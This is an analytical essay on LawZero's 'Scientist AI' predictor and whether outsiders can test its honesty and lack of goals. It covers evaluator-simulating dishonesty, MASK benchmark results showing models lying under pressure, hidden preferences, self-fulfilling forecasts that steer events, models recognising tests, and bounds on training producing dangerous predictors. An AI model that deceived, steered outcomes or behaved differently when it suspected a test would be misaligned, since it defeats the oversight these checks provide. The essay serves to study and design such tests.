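Friedl and colleagues prove that if evaluators make mistakes during training and a system can learn to predict those mistakes, then every system that performs perfectly in training is dishonest. For example, an engineer who always overlooks one kind of bug will reward the system for calling code with that bug correct. Random mistakes do less harm, because if she mislabels 5% of the code at random, the true label is still the best prediction of the label she will give.

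Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to non-agentic systems, and they name the Scientist AI as an example. This seems right, because their argument requires only that training selects a system for its answers, and a system can reproduce an engineer's verdicts without having goals.

They were referring to the 2025 proposal, and LawZero replied in its July 2026 paper, a month after theirs. Francis Rhys Ward is an author of both, so the two papers are better read as work on a shared problem than as an attack and a defence, and LawZero's reply is not an independent assessment of how far the theorem applies.

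### LawZero's reply and what it denies

Bengio and colleagues rely first on factual syntax, a form of words used in the training data only for facts. It lets a user ask for the probability that "X is true" in the world, rather than whether somebody would say X. The Predictor will rarely have seen the truth of X recorded as a fact. But it learns the same language for observed and unobserved matters, and Bengio and colleagues expect the meaning to carry over, much as a reader can understand a new sentence.

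Training also makes the Predictor practise judging whether claims are true. Whenever a record shows that somebody claimed X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, and the Predictor must give it a probability. If these intermediate statements did not support the final answer, the probabilities would contradict one another, and the training objective would penalize this.

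Bengio and colleagues' design appears to conflict with two of the theorem's premises, though they don't say which premises they reject. The first is that training rewards agreement with an evaluator, but nobody grades the Predictor's answer to "X is true". The second is indifference, but they require a training objective with a single lowest point, at P_n, so a Predictor that repeated an expert error would score worse than one that matched the posterior. If either premise failed in practice, the theorem would not apply.

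However, contextualization may still introduce an evaluator. The Predictor could learn that "X is true" means "the process that sorts the records would have marked X as a fact". If that process made no mistakes on the training data, the two meanings would agree on every factual record, just as the engineer's labels agreed with the truth about the code.

A similar confusion can arise with claims that people make. Suppose thousands of doctors wrote that stress causes stomach ulcers. "Doctors believed that stress causes stomach ulcers" would explain this at least as well as "stress causes stomach ulcers", so a Predictor could learn to use factual syntax for the prevailing belief. Bengio and colleagues argue that the Predictor should instead learn the intended meaning, because a single fact can explain measurements as well as claims in many languages, while a meaning that drifted towards opinion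 would need extra complexity to fit all the evidence. This argument is plausible for medicine or physics, where measurements are plentiful, but less convincing for history or people's motives, where nearly all the evidence is testimony.

The denial of indifference also has a gap. A single lowest point distinguishes P_n from its rivals only if training gets close enough to it, and a real training run will stop short, at a level of error that many different Predictors share. In addition, Bengio and colleagues require the objective to have a single lowest point but have not presented a finished objective that does.

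Even perfect training would make the Predictor honest only in LawZero's sense. The training objective scores the probabilities that the Predictor reports, so it can't penalize knowledge that never affects them. Bengio and colleagues accept that the Predictor might hold such knowledge in its internal layers in a form it can't put into words, and acknowledge that the problem is "not fully resolved". They argue that their safety case still holds because serious harm would require coordinated wrong answers, which training is unlikely to produce.

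In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk from the previous November, Bengio (2025) also acknowledged that the system might know something and answer that it doesn't know, but he said that with enough data and computation people could trust its confident answers. He thought this was enough for safety, because a guardrail can refuse any action whose risk is uncertain. That argument depends on factual statements keeping their intended meaning. When an audience member asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio said that this meaning might drift. He suggested tests that compare how the system and an ordinary language model understand a statement. Such tests could catch a strange meaning, but they might miss a drift towards human opinion, since an ordinary language model has learned from human opinion too.

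An outsider would need the training code to confirm that nobody grades the answers and that the training objective is minimized at P_n. They would also need the sorting rules and a sample of sorted records to look for an evaluator hidden in contextualization. Queries can test whether factual syntax means what LawZero intends, but they can't replace inspecting the code, rules and records.

### Looking for the evaluator's mistakes

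The simplest test is to ask about the same claim twice, once as "X is true" and once as "most experts say X". The table shows hypothetical answers from an honest Predictor and from an evaluation simulator that has learned to predict expert opinion.

| Claim | "Most experts say X" (both systems) | "X is true" (honest) | "X is true" (simulator) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts accept it, and they are right | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
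| Many people believe it, but experts rightly reject it | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Experts accept it, but the data point the other way | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Experts wrongly accept it, and the data don't reveal the error | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

A tester can clearly distinguish an honest Predictor from a simulator of experts only on claims where the data contradict the experts. A tester can use popular myths to check whether a system imitates the general public, but a simulator of experts rejects them as readily as an honest Predictor does. When experts are wrong and the data don't show it, an honest Predictor makes the same mistake. A single wrong answer therefore can't prove that a Predictor is dishonest, and a tester has to gather cases in which better use of the available evidence would have revealed the error.

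Many past expert errors have since been corrected, but they can't be used to distinguish a Predictor trained on recent data from a simulator of today's experts. For example, most doctors attributed stomach ulcers mainly to stress and acid until the 1980s, when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium was a major cause. Both systems would answer a question about ulcers correctly because their training data include the correction. Telling the Predictor to imagine that it is 1980 doesn't help, because the context x adds to the training data and can't remove anything from them.

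A proper historical test requires a separate Predictor trained only on records from before the correction. The developer could build one, or publish enough of the method for others to build a small one. The tester would then compare claims that experts later abandoned with claims that they still hold. Without the second group, a Predictor that marked down every consensus by 0.2 would seem to have detected the errors. An honest Predictor should mark down the abandoned claims more, on average, at least where the early evidence already counted against them. A positive result would show that the method can produce a Predictor that does more than repeat expert opinion. It would be weaker evidence about the large model that the public uses, because the developer trained that model on different data.

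Discoveries made after the data cutoff allow a test of the actual system, because they can let people check answers about something that was latent. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle first observed it through a telescope in September 1846. A tester could collect experts' predictions about experiments in progress, ask the Predictor about the same experiments, seal the answers and wait for the results.

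Suppose the experts' majority view proves wrong in 30 of 300 experiments. A simulator of expert opinion would give the majority view every time. Suppose the Predictor contradicts the majority 20 times. If it had picked those cases at random, it would be right in about 2 of them, because the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If it were right in 15, it would almost certainly have found something in the evidence that most experts missed. If it never contradicted the majority, it might be a simulator or an honest Predictor with no better information. The tester would also need assurance that the data end at the stated cutoff and that the scaffold can't search the internet for the results.

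A tester who doesn't want to wait can use the code example again and plant the errors herself. She writes programs with subtle flaws, asks experienced engineers to review them, and keeps the flawed programs that most of the engineers approve. She also keeps some sound programs that they approve, since otherwise a system that gave every program a low probability of being correct would pass. She can run the flawed programs to confirm the flaws, so she knows the honest posterior for "this program always gives the right output" is 0.

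A Predictor that called the flawed programs correct might be honest but no better than the engineers at reading code. Follow-up questions can help distinguish this from dishonesty. Suppose one program fails on the input 17, and the Predictor gives a probability of 0.90 to "this program gives the wrong output for the input 17". To be coherent, it must then give at most 0.10 to "this program always gives the right output". An answer of 0.80 would be a contradiction that favours the engineers' mistaken opinion. One such case could be an accident, but the same pattern across a hundred programs would strongly suggest that the Predictor had information about the flaws that it did not use in its answers to the main question. A general coherence test is less informative because it does not check whose opinion the contradictions favour.

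All these tests need an answer key, which some human procedure has to produce, such as running a program or waiting for an experiment. An evaluation simulator, which predicts the result of that procedure rather than the true answer, would pass every test, however good the questions were. Stronger procedures reduce the danger, because the simulator is then wrong only where the procedure is. But people have no way to check the answers to some questions, and a Predictor more capable than its testers would be most useful for those.

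### Answers under pressure

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) point out in *The MASK Benchmark* that many published honesty benchmarks score whether answers are true, so a model that knows more appears more honest. They instead test whether what a language model says under pressure contradicts what it says when nothing is at stake.

Ren and colleagues use 1,500 examples, each about a fact that people can verify, such as whether the poverty rate in the United States was above 5% in 2020 (it was 11.4%). They first give the model a task in which a false statement would be useful, such as writing a press statement or a grant proposal. They then ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the claim from each answer, and a program compares the claims. If the neutral answers agree, the researchers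 treat them as the model's belief. They count the model's statement in the first task as a lie if it contradicts that belief, whether or not the belief is correct.

*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) uses the same benchmark and lists its six kinds of pressure. Three invite the model to misstate a well-known fact, invent statistics or write disinformation. A fourth has it continue a draft that contains falsehoods, and a fifth tests whether it defends a falsehood it produced earlier. In the sixth, the prompt privately gives the model a fact and encourages it to tell the user something else. The tester doesn't need neutral questions for the sixth kind, because the tester has supplied the fact.

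Ren and colleagues tested 30 models. Among the ten whose results they highlight, the share of examples on which a model lied ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63.0% for Grok 2, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. None of the models they compare was openly honest in more than 46% of cases, since many evaded the question or showed no stable belief. These models date from early 2025 or before, and their developers have since released much more capable ones, so the figures are best read as a historical baseline. Small differences between models mean little, because the automatic verdicts agreed with the researchers' own on only 86.4% of the 150 examples they labelled by hand.

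The relation to scale is more likely to last. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs but to lie more often under pressure (rank correlations of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty). Ren and colleagues conclude that honesty depends heavily on choices in design and later training, which is a good reason not to infer a Scientist AI's honesty from its accuracy.

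The benchmark would need changes before it could test a Scientist AI. It counts evasion as not lying, so a system that answered every question with "noprediction" would receive a perfect honesty score. A tester should report how often the system answers alongside how often it lies. Ren and colleagues also deliberately exclude lies of omission, so the benchmark would not detect the failure Bengio concedes, in which a system knows something and withholds it.

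The pressure would also have to take another form, because the Predictor returns a probability and doesn't write press statements. A tester could ask for the probability that the poverty rate was above 5%, then add a record to the context showing that a manager demanded a figure below 5%, and ask again. In LawZero's design, the record is evidence only that somebody made the demand, so the answer should hardly change. The tester should choose facts that the data firmly establish, because on an uncertain question a manager's insistence on a low figure might be a clue that the true figure is high, and an honest Predictor would be right to change its answer.

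Giving way to whoever is asking was a common failure among the language models of early 2025, and a Predictor that resisted every such demand would have shown that it doesn't do this. It could still be an evaluation simulator, which would report what experts believe both in the neutral condition and under pressure. If the experts were wrong, it would repeat their error in both conditions, and the benchmark would record that error as a sincere belief.

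## Testing whether the predictor has goals

A Predictor could resist every demand from the people who question it and still favour an outcome that none of them asked for. For instance, if it preferred a world with more nuclear power, it might report each reactor's risk as slightly lower than it had inferred. To test for this, outsiders need a definition of a goal that fits a system that outputs only a number.

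### What counts as having a goal

Fornasiere and colleagues divide agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. They call a system goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. For example, a chess engine prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained only to match its data has no such preference, but one trained with double weight on one class does.

A system's affordances are the ways it can affect the world. A set of scales has almost none because it can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. The Predictor's only affordance is its answer, but that answer can have large effects if a hospital or a government acts on it. The claim that the Predictor is not an agent therefore depends mostly on it not being goal-directed.

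A preference is hard to observe, so researchers have proposed ways to infer one from behaviour. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A tester could apply this to a Predictor by asking it twice for the chance of rain, once after telling it that a town will buy 10,000 umbrellas if the published chance is above 50%, and once after telling it that the town will buy them only if the chance is below 50%. The purchase doesn't affect the weather, so an honest forecast should be the same both times. The tester should toss a coin to decide which rule to state first, so that the order carries no information.

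This test is unreliable when the answer affects the event being predicted. If depositors will read a forecast of whether their bank will fail, an honest forecaster has to account for their reaction, and the forecast should change if they would react differently. So the tester should vary only those effects of an answer that don't influence the predicted event.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores a system on how much better an observer can predict its choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. If a system with two options took the one that served the goal 90% of the time, the score would be about 0.53 bits per choice, out of a maximum of 1. At 60%, it would be only 0.03. The score is zero for any outcome the system can't influence, so a tester has to ask questions whose answers have effects. The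 tester also has to specify a goal or a family of goals, and a low score is no evidence about the others.

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) show in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* that a system's past behaviour only places bounds on what it will do in new situations, even when the system acts on a model of the world.

A Predictor without goals can still model agents that have them. LawZero gives the example of a footballer at the World Cup who tries to predict his own team's result. He can make sure he is right by predicting defeat and then playing badly. The Predictor should be able to forecast that he will do this, but it should never influence events to make its own predictions come true.

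LawZero's plain-language definition is less precise than the formal one and doesn't quite capture the difference. Under this definition, which appears in a footnote, a system cares about consequences if the consequences of its outputs influence those outputs in any way. Taken literally, this would include the honest forecaster who allows for depositors' reactions.

### Consequence-invariance

Bengio and colleagues define consequence-invariance by shuffling possible futures. A shuffle, written σ, exchanges possible histories of the world with one another. It must leave the past unchanged, including the training data and whatever caused them, and preserve the probabilities that the prior assigns. For example, if a fair coin will be tossed next year, a shuffle could exchange each history in which it lands heads with the matching history in which it lands tails, along with everything that follows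 from the toss.

A Predictor is consequence-invariant if

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

for every shuffle and every query, where σx and σy are the statements that describe the shuffled histories. If heads will give a contract to one firm and tails will give it to an otherwise identical rival, the Predictor must give both firms the same chance. The honest posterior P_n meets the condition because it depends only on the prior and the data, and a shuffle changes neither.

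The definition extends to training. An objective is consequence-invariant if it gives a Predictor and its shuffled version the same score. A training process is consequence-invariant if it is exactly as likely to move from one Predictor to another as from the first one's shuffled version to the second's.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the condition with a random walk. A marker on a number line moves one place left or right at each step, and the published prediction affects which way it goes. If the Predictor gives a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 of moving right, the marker moves right with exactly that probability, so any answer in this range is correct once published. Answers below 1/4 have the same effect as 1/4, and answers above 3/4 have the same effect as 3/4.

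Reflecting the number line about 0 is a shuffle, because the prior favours neither direction. For a marker at position z, a consequence-invariant Predictor must satisfy

Q(right | z) = 1 − Q(right | −z).

If the predictor gives a 0.7 probability of moving right at −3, it must give 0.3 at +3. To steer the marker to +5 from both positions, it would have to give more than 0.5 at each, because both are to the left of +5. The two probabilities would then add up to more than 1, which the condition rules out. The table shows the probability of moving right at four positions for four ways of answering.

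| Behaviour | −7 | −3 | +3 | +7 | Consequence-invariant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 0.5 everywhere | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Yes |
| Steers to +5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | No |
| Steers to 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Steers to +5 on the right and to −5 on the left | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | Yes |

All four Predictors would be perfectly calibrated, because their answers come true at the stated rates. A calibration test would not detect the steering.

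### What the condition allows

The Predictor that steers to 0 would keep the marker within two places of 0 about 93% of the time in the long run, and it would still be consequence-invariant. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap, which arises because reflection leaves 0 unchanged. The last row of the table is as troubling, because a tester who only started the marker on the right would see the Predictor move it to +5.

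More symmetry gives more protection. In a second example, the positions form a circle and the starting point is chosen at random after deployment. The Predictor then can't treat any position differently from the others, so it can't steer towards one. Bengio and colleagues say that the protection depends on how many shuffles turn an outcome into a different one that the Predictor can express, but they don't analyse how many such shuffles exist in realistic cases.

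A Predictor that answered 0.7 to every question would also pass a test of consequence-invariance. It would be useless, and incoherent because it would give 0.7 to both "right" and "left". Passing the test therefore means little unless the Predictor also passes tests of accuracy.

The condition also depends on the prior probabilities assigned to the Predictor's own answers. In the random walk, Bengio and colleagues assume that every set of answers was equally likely beforehand. If the prior had instead given probability 1 to the Predictor steering to +5, the steering answers would have been the honest posterior and met the condition. They conclude that any definition the honest posterior satisfies must depend on the prior in this way. An outsider would have to see the prior, or a good description of it, before concluding much from a pass.

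A Predictor could match the honest posterior P_n everywhere except on a few hundred questions about whether certain chemicals are toxic, where it wrongly says that they are safe. The toxicity of a chemical is already settled, so no shuffle changes it, and the false answers don't break the condition even though they are dishonest. If the false answers were about the future, a shuffle might expose them by turning one of these questions into another that the Predictor answered honestly, but the tester would still have to find the right question among perhaps a billion. Against such errors, Bengio and colleagues rely on their separate argument that training is unlikely to coordinate them.

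### Why queries can't certify the training

Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariance of the objective and the training process, but not of the trained Predictor. A network that starts with random weights makes lopsided errors, and training will not remove all of them. If a Predictor gave 0.7 at −3 and 0.4 at +3, it would violate the equation, but the cause might be an ordinary error.

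The training requirement has been described as "difficult to test or certify from black-box behavior". One reason is that a tester has to produce a shuffle to show a violation, which is hard outside simple examples. Exchanging "the bank fails" with "the bank survives" is not a valid shuffle, because the two are not equally likely and have different causes and effects. A valid shuffle has to preserve the logic of the whole world. A tester can build a small one with a coin toss, but it will cover only what depends on that toss.

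The requirement also concerns how likely each training step is, but a tester with query access sees only one finished Predictor. To test the requirement directly, someone would have to train many Predictors from a given starting point and many from its shuffled version, then compare the results.

Even a successful comparison would leave a gap in the argument. Bengio and colleagues also informally require that nothing in training reward or select a Predictor for the effects of its answers. They argue that an objective that rewarded preferred outcomes would break the formal condition, but they leave the exact relation between the two requirements to future work. They think a developer could write an objective that has the formal property by construction, in which case the best evidence would be the training code.

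### Questions with several honest answers

When people react to a forecast, more than one answer can be accurate. Suppose that depositors leave their money in a bank if the published chance of failure is below 20%, and the bank then has a 5% chance of failing. If the published chance is 20% or more, they withdraw their money and the chance of failure rises to 90%. Both 0.05 and 0.90 would be accurate once published. In general, an answer q is self-fulfilling if

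q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where "do(publish q)" tells the Predictor to assume that the system publishes q, whatever it would otherwise have published.

For some questions, no forecast stays accurate once it is published. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever the forecast chance of a traffic jam is at least 50%, and this cuts the actual chance from 80% to 20%. Every forecast will then be wrong by at least 30 percentage points. Bengio and colleagues propose that the scaffold publish an answer whose error is close to the smallest possible.

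A forecaster who wanted a good score would publish 0.05 rather than 0.90, and so save the bank. An accurate forecast of q has an expected Brier penalty of q(1 − q), which is 0.0475 for 0.05 and 0.09 for 0.90. But if a run made failure 99% likely, the expected penalty for forecasting 0.99 would be 0.0099, and the forecaster would do better by causing the run. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that all strictly proper scoring rules reward more predictable outcomes in this way, and that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

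A forecaster can get its best score by publishing a false probability. Suppose the probability of an event is 0.1 plus 0.8 times the probability the forecaster publishes. The only accurate forecast is then 0.5, which has an expected squared-error penalty of 0.25. Publishing 1 would raise the true probability to 0.9 and cut the expected penalty to (1 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10.

LawZero's main protection is to train the Predictor on a fixed dataset, so that it is never scored on outcomes its own answers helped to cause. Hudson lists several ways an incentive to influence outcomes could arise even if nobody intended it. A model might learn to search for the prediction with the best expected score. Market competition might favour models whose predictions shape events. A model trained only on historical data might also start to steer events once its answers affect them.

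This last possibility is a particular concern for a Scientist AI, because a system that outputs the posterior and one that seeks the smallest penalty would give the same answers on historical records, much as an honest system and an evaluation simulator agree throughout training. Bengio and colleagues respond by training the Predictor on questions about what would happen if the system published a given answer, without letting any training signal flow back through that answer. They also suggest adding small artificial cases in which predictions affect outcomes. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that it is still an open problem to ensure the Predictor evaluates such hypothetical questions accurately.

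Hudson's remedy is to make forecasters compete. Suppose a decision-maker must choose between two actions, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, and will take the one with the better forecast. Under a logarithmic score, an honest forecaster's expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.69. If the forecaster falsely gives the first action a 0.2 chance, the decision-maker takes the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. If two forecasters answer instead, and each receives its own score minus the other's, an easier outcome raises both scores equally. Neither then gains by bringing that outcome about, but each still gains by being more accurate than the other.

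Hudson proves that the decision-maker then takes the best action in every equilibrium, provided that the decision rule is suitable and the forecasters know the true probabilities. In toy-environment experiments, this kind of training could also remove manipulation that a model had already learned. A developer who scored a Predictor on real outcomes would need a remedy like this.

Even without a scoring incentive, some part of the system has to choose between 0.05 and 0.90. LawZero gives this choice to the scaffold, but its researchers have suggested conflicting rules for making it. In March 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues proposed a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the answer that commits least about the future. If that means the answer closest to 50%, the system would publish 0.90 and start the bank run. In July, Bengio and colleagues allowed the scaffold to prefer the answer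 with the lower predicted harm, as long as the rule is explicit and audited. The system would then publish 0.05 and avoid the bank run, but the system as a whole would be openly choosing between outcomes.

### A query test for hidden preferences

A tester could look for a hidden preference by finding cases in which none of these rules favours either answer. Suppose a committee choosing between two sites for a data centre will pick site A with 90% probability if the published forecast for A is above 50%, and with 10% probability otherwise. Forecasts of 90% and 10% are both self-fulfilling and equally far from 50%, and the outcome is equally predictable under either.

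The tester makes one site better for some goal that an AI system might have, such as gaining computing power or avoiding inspections. She keeps the sites equal in other respects, including safety as far as she can, and tosses a coin to decide which one to call A. She repeats the test with different committees and projects. If the system had no preference, about half its answers would favour the goal. At the usual 5% significance level, she would need about 190 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a system that favoured the goal 60% of the time, and about 780 for one that favoured it 55% of the time.

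A pattern in the system's choices could have several causes. If the system always favoured whichever site was called A, the wording would be the likely cause. If it favoured the safer site, the scaffold might be applying its rule about harm, so the tester needs to know that rule and should count only the choices the rule doesn't explain. She could also make one outcome more predictable than the other. If the system kept choosing the predictable outcome, it would be behaving like a forecaster trained on its score, which would cast doubt on the developer's account of the training. The most serious result would be a steady preference for fewer inspections that no published rule explains. An even split would be evidence only against the goals she had tested for.

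The scaffold makes the final choice in this test, but a Predictor with a goal could influence it. When the scaffold asked what would happen if it published 0.1, the Predictor could answer 0.3. Then 0.1 would no longer look self-fulfilling, so the scaffold would publish 0.9. A tester who can ask the Predictor these hypothetical questions directly can detect this by comparing its answers with the right ones, which are in the description of the case. She should look for errors that repeatedly favour the same kind of outcome. If the interface doesn't accept such questions, she sees only the scaffold's choice and can't tell which component caused the pattern.

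A goal about the real world might also fail to show up in invented cases. The tester could attach small real consequences to the answer, for example by promising to give $100 to one of two charities, chosen at random with probabilities set by the published answer. Larger stakes would be more informative but harder to justify.

### Could the Predictor recognize a test?

Current language models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real interactions. Shown one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model, would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), whose work Bengio and colleagues cite, found that awareness of a test also changed how readily some reasoning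 models complied with harmful requests, though some became more compliant and others less.

Bengio and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper, *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations*. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network, and developers often use it during training. Bengio and colleagues cautiously suggest that a model that can detect dropout might therefore be able to detect that it is being trained.

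The Predictor should be worse than a chatbot at recognising tests, because by definition it has no memory of earlier queries. It couldn't behave well for the first 10,000 queries and then change, or notice that one person had sent 500 odd questions about data centres. But it could react to clues within a single query. A question about an invented committee with probabilities of exactly 0.9 and 0.1 looks like a test, and a system could answer honestly whenever a question looks invented, without any memory. The scaffold may also supply some memory, since Bengio and colleagues allow the context for harm estimates to include a history of earlier queries.

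If a tester copies a query word for word from ordinary use, with the same context, the Predictor cannot treat it differently, because it has no memory. Its answer can vary only through chance, such as the random choice of intermediate statements. Testers could therefore learn how the Predictor behaves in real use by rerunning a sample of logged queries, although they would still need some way of judging the answers.

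An outsider would need access to the logs to check whether the system carries memory between queries, and some assurance that the scaffold adds no hidden context. Queries alone can't provide that assurance. If the answer to a repeated question changed after certain other queries, the system would appear to have a memory, but even a thousand unchanged answers wouldn't prove that it had none.

### Could goals emerge without a reward?

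Critics of the 2025 proposal have argued that LawZero draws too sharp a line between agents and predictors. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but the same network becomes a player as soon as somebody makes the moves it rates highest. Likewise, if engineers ask a Predictor which code will make a robot work and install whatever it rates highest, its answers affect the world much as an agent's choices would.

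Bengio and colleagues want to put any agency of this kind in code that people can audit. Defenders of the approach also distinguish the two chess programs by what would happen if people started playing the lowest-rated move. A program with the goal of winning would reverse its ratings, while one that only judged moves would keep them the same. *Discovering Agents* uses the same test, and a Predictor could pass it even if people used its answers to run a robot. The argument doesn't extend to questions with several self-fulfilling answers, because accuracy alone doesn't determine which one to give.

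Goals might also form inside the network. A capable Predictor has to learn how agents get what they want, and it will probably form hypotheses about itself, since it is part of the world it predicts. Critics suggest that what it learns about deceptive agents could carry over into its own answers. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* goes further, claiming that enough intelligence can lead "trivially" to affordances and goals, but it offers no argument for this claim.

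In a more careful version of the objection, errors in the Predictor's model of the world could have the same effects as a goal, without any hidden motive. In the random walk, for example, a Predictor that mistook +5 for a natural resting place would forecast movement towards it. The forecasts would come true, and the marker would settle at +5 just as it would if the Predictor had the goal of moving it there. The difference may not matter much to people affected by the result.

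LawZero first replies that the honest posterior, which is the target of training, can contain detailed models of malicious agents without being one, just as a historian can understand a tyrant. If a hidden agent were the best explanation of the data, Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor's explanations to reveal it and its harm estimates to rise, so the guardrail would withhold more answers. They accept that a real Predictor might instead develop an internal process that pursues a goal. They argue that, to do serious harm, this process would have to appear in the statements the Explainer proposes or produce coordinated errors on many safety questions, and that training gives no signal that would lead towards such a pattern.

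A model trained to match fixed records gets no feedback from its effects, while one rewarded over several years for a company's share price would almost certainly learn to influence the world. This is a good reason to expect less agency in the predictor than in a system trained for results, but a weaker reason to expect none. A single learned tendency could produce many coordinated errors at once, and it might never appear in the Explainer's statements. Queries would miss a tendency that appeared only in untested situations, which is why some researchers search the network's activations for hidden objectives.

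Critics also worry that a Predictor could in principle influence its successors through the effects of its answers on the world. Bengio and colleagues keep those effects out of the current training run, but allow them into the dataset for the next one as ordinary records. Nothing in either run would reward a Predictor for influencing the next version. The danger would grow if somebody chose between versions by how well their forecasts had turned out, because a version that made its own forecasts come true would have an advantage. LawZero's requirements forbid the developer from choosing between saved versions this way, but they don't bind customers, who might well prefer the forecaster with the better record.

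## Checking the training process behind the safety proof

The safety case for a Scientist AI depends on how its developer trains it. Bengio and colleagues prove that the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two numbers, one for how common such Predictors are before training and one for how much training favours them. They argue that the product is small, but nobody has measured either number. An outsider can check the proof on paper, but she needs experiments on many training runs to test the numbers. She also needs the records of the run that produced a particular system to know whether the argument applies to it.

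### The theorem

The designers first name a harmful event, H, such as the system escaping human control. They then compare how likely H is if the guardrailed system answers queries as usual with how likely it is if the system returns "noprediction" to every query. A Predictor is dangerous if answering raises the log-odds of H by more than A_safe, a limit the designers choose. With A_safe at 0.7, or roughly a doubling of the odds, a Predictor that raised the risk from 1% to 3% would be dangerous, while one that raised it to 1.5% would not. The definition applies whatever the cause of the increase, including ordinary errors and hidden goals.

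Both probabilities come from the honest posterior P_n, so a Predictor could cause real harm without counting as dangerous if the training data contained little evidence of the hazard.

The proof groups Predictors into loss bands. Loss is the training score that measures how far a Predictor is from P_n, and each band contains the Predictors whose loss falls within a narrow interval, such as 0.50 to 0.51. Predictors in the same band are about equally wrong overall, though they may be wrong about different things.

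If we sort a vast number of untrained networks with random weights into bands, R_shell is the fraction of dangerous Predictors in the worst band. C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band. If C_bad is 1,000, dangerous Predictors are at most 1,000 times as common among a band's trained Predictors as among its untrained ones.

The theorem states that, at every training step t,

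Pr(dangerous at step t) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof adds up the bands:

Pr(dangerous at step t) = Σ Pr(dangerous | band) × Pr(band) ≤ Σ C_bad × R_shell × Pr(band).

The probabilities of the bands sum to 1, so the bound simplifies to C_bad × R_shell. If R_shell were one in a million and C_bad were 1,000, at most 1 in 1,000 training runs would yield a dangerous Predictor. If C_bad were instead a million, the bound would be 1, and the theorem would rule out nothing. The proof assumes that C_bad is finite, but a separate argument is needed to show that the product is small.

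The bound describes a distribution of training runs that differ in their random starting weights and data order. An outsider examines the Predictor from a single run, which is either dangerous or not, so she can use the theorem only to set a probability of danger before testing. Suppose she accepts a probability of 1 in 1,000 and has a test that catches 90% of dangerous Predictors. A clean result would lower the probability to about 1 in 10,000. If the test also raises a false alarm for 1% of safe Predictors, an alarm would raise the probability to only about 8%. A developer could therefore use the theorem to dismiss a warning, which would be reasonable only if there were good evidence for the 1 in 1,000.

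### Are dangerous Predictors rare?

Fornasiere and colleagues offer the basic intuition that pursuing a goal in a complex world takes many coordinated choices, which a network with random weights is unlikely to make by chance. This is not enough for the theorem, which also requires dangerous Predictors to be rare among those that are already fairly accurate.

Bengio and colleagues illustrate the argument with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot, where H is severe harm to a number of users who were healthy at the start. The chatbot would have to influence each user gradually, and the Predictor would have to pass one harmful reply after another as safe. Suppose there are 100 critical replies for each of 100 users, and 1% of the Predictors in a band misjudge any given reply. If the errors were independent, the fraction of Predictors making all 10,000 of them would be

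0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000.

They warn that the 1% is only illustrative and that the theorem does not assume independent errors. R_shell is the actual fraction of Predictors that show the whole pattern, however their errors are related.

Without independence, the figure can be very different. Suppose one Predictor in 1,000 underestimates every harm that builds up slowly. That Predictor would misjudge all 10,000 replies for the same reason, so the dangerous fraction would be at least 1 in 1,000, and a C_bad of 1,000 would make the bound useless.

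A simple fault, with no hidden plan behind it, could also cause errors on every query at once. A Predictor that ignored whether an answer was to be released or withheld would give the same risk of harm in both cases, and the guardrail would release everything. Such a fault seems quite likely early in training, before the network has learned what releasing an answer means. Bengio and colleagues require training to give a minimum weight to these safety questions, so further training should remove the fault, and anyone who could query the Predictor directly would find it quickly.

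Bengio and colleagues' appendix gives a geometric version of the argument. It treats a Predictor's errors as a direction in a space with roughly one dimension for each query. Suppose there are 10,000 dimensions, of which 100 matter for a particular harm. If the direction were random, about 1% of the errors' squared size would fall on those 100 dimensions. If the harm required 5%, the appendix's formula puts the chance of reaching that share below 10^−89. This result depends on the direction being random. If 5% of the squared size naturally fell there, perhaps because rare harms are hard to learn about, the dangerous pattern would be typical. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the pattern can stop being rare in this way, and they have not shown that it is rare for any specific harm.

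### Could training favour them?

The argument for a limited C_bad is that consequence-invariant training has no signal pointing towards danger. Training could still favour dangerous Predictors by accident if danger correlated with something that does influence training, such as the steepness of the loss.

Bengio and colleagues expect the logarithm of this accidental increase to grow with the number of errors that the harm requires, not with the far larger number of possible queries. In the geometric example, an increase of e^100, or about 10^43, would still leave a bound of about 10^−46. A very large C_bad is therefore acceptable if dangerous Predictors are rare enough, but if R_shell is only one in a million, a C_bad of a million is already too large.

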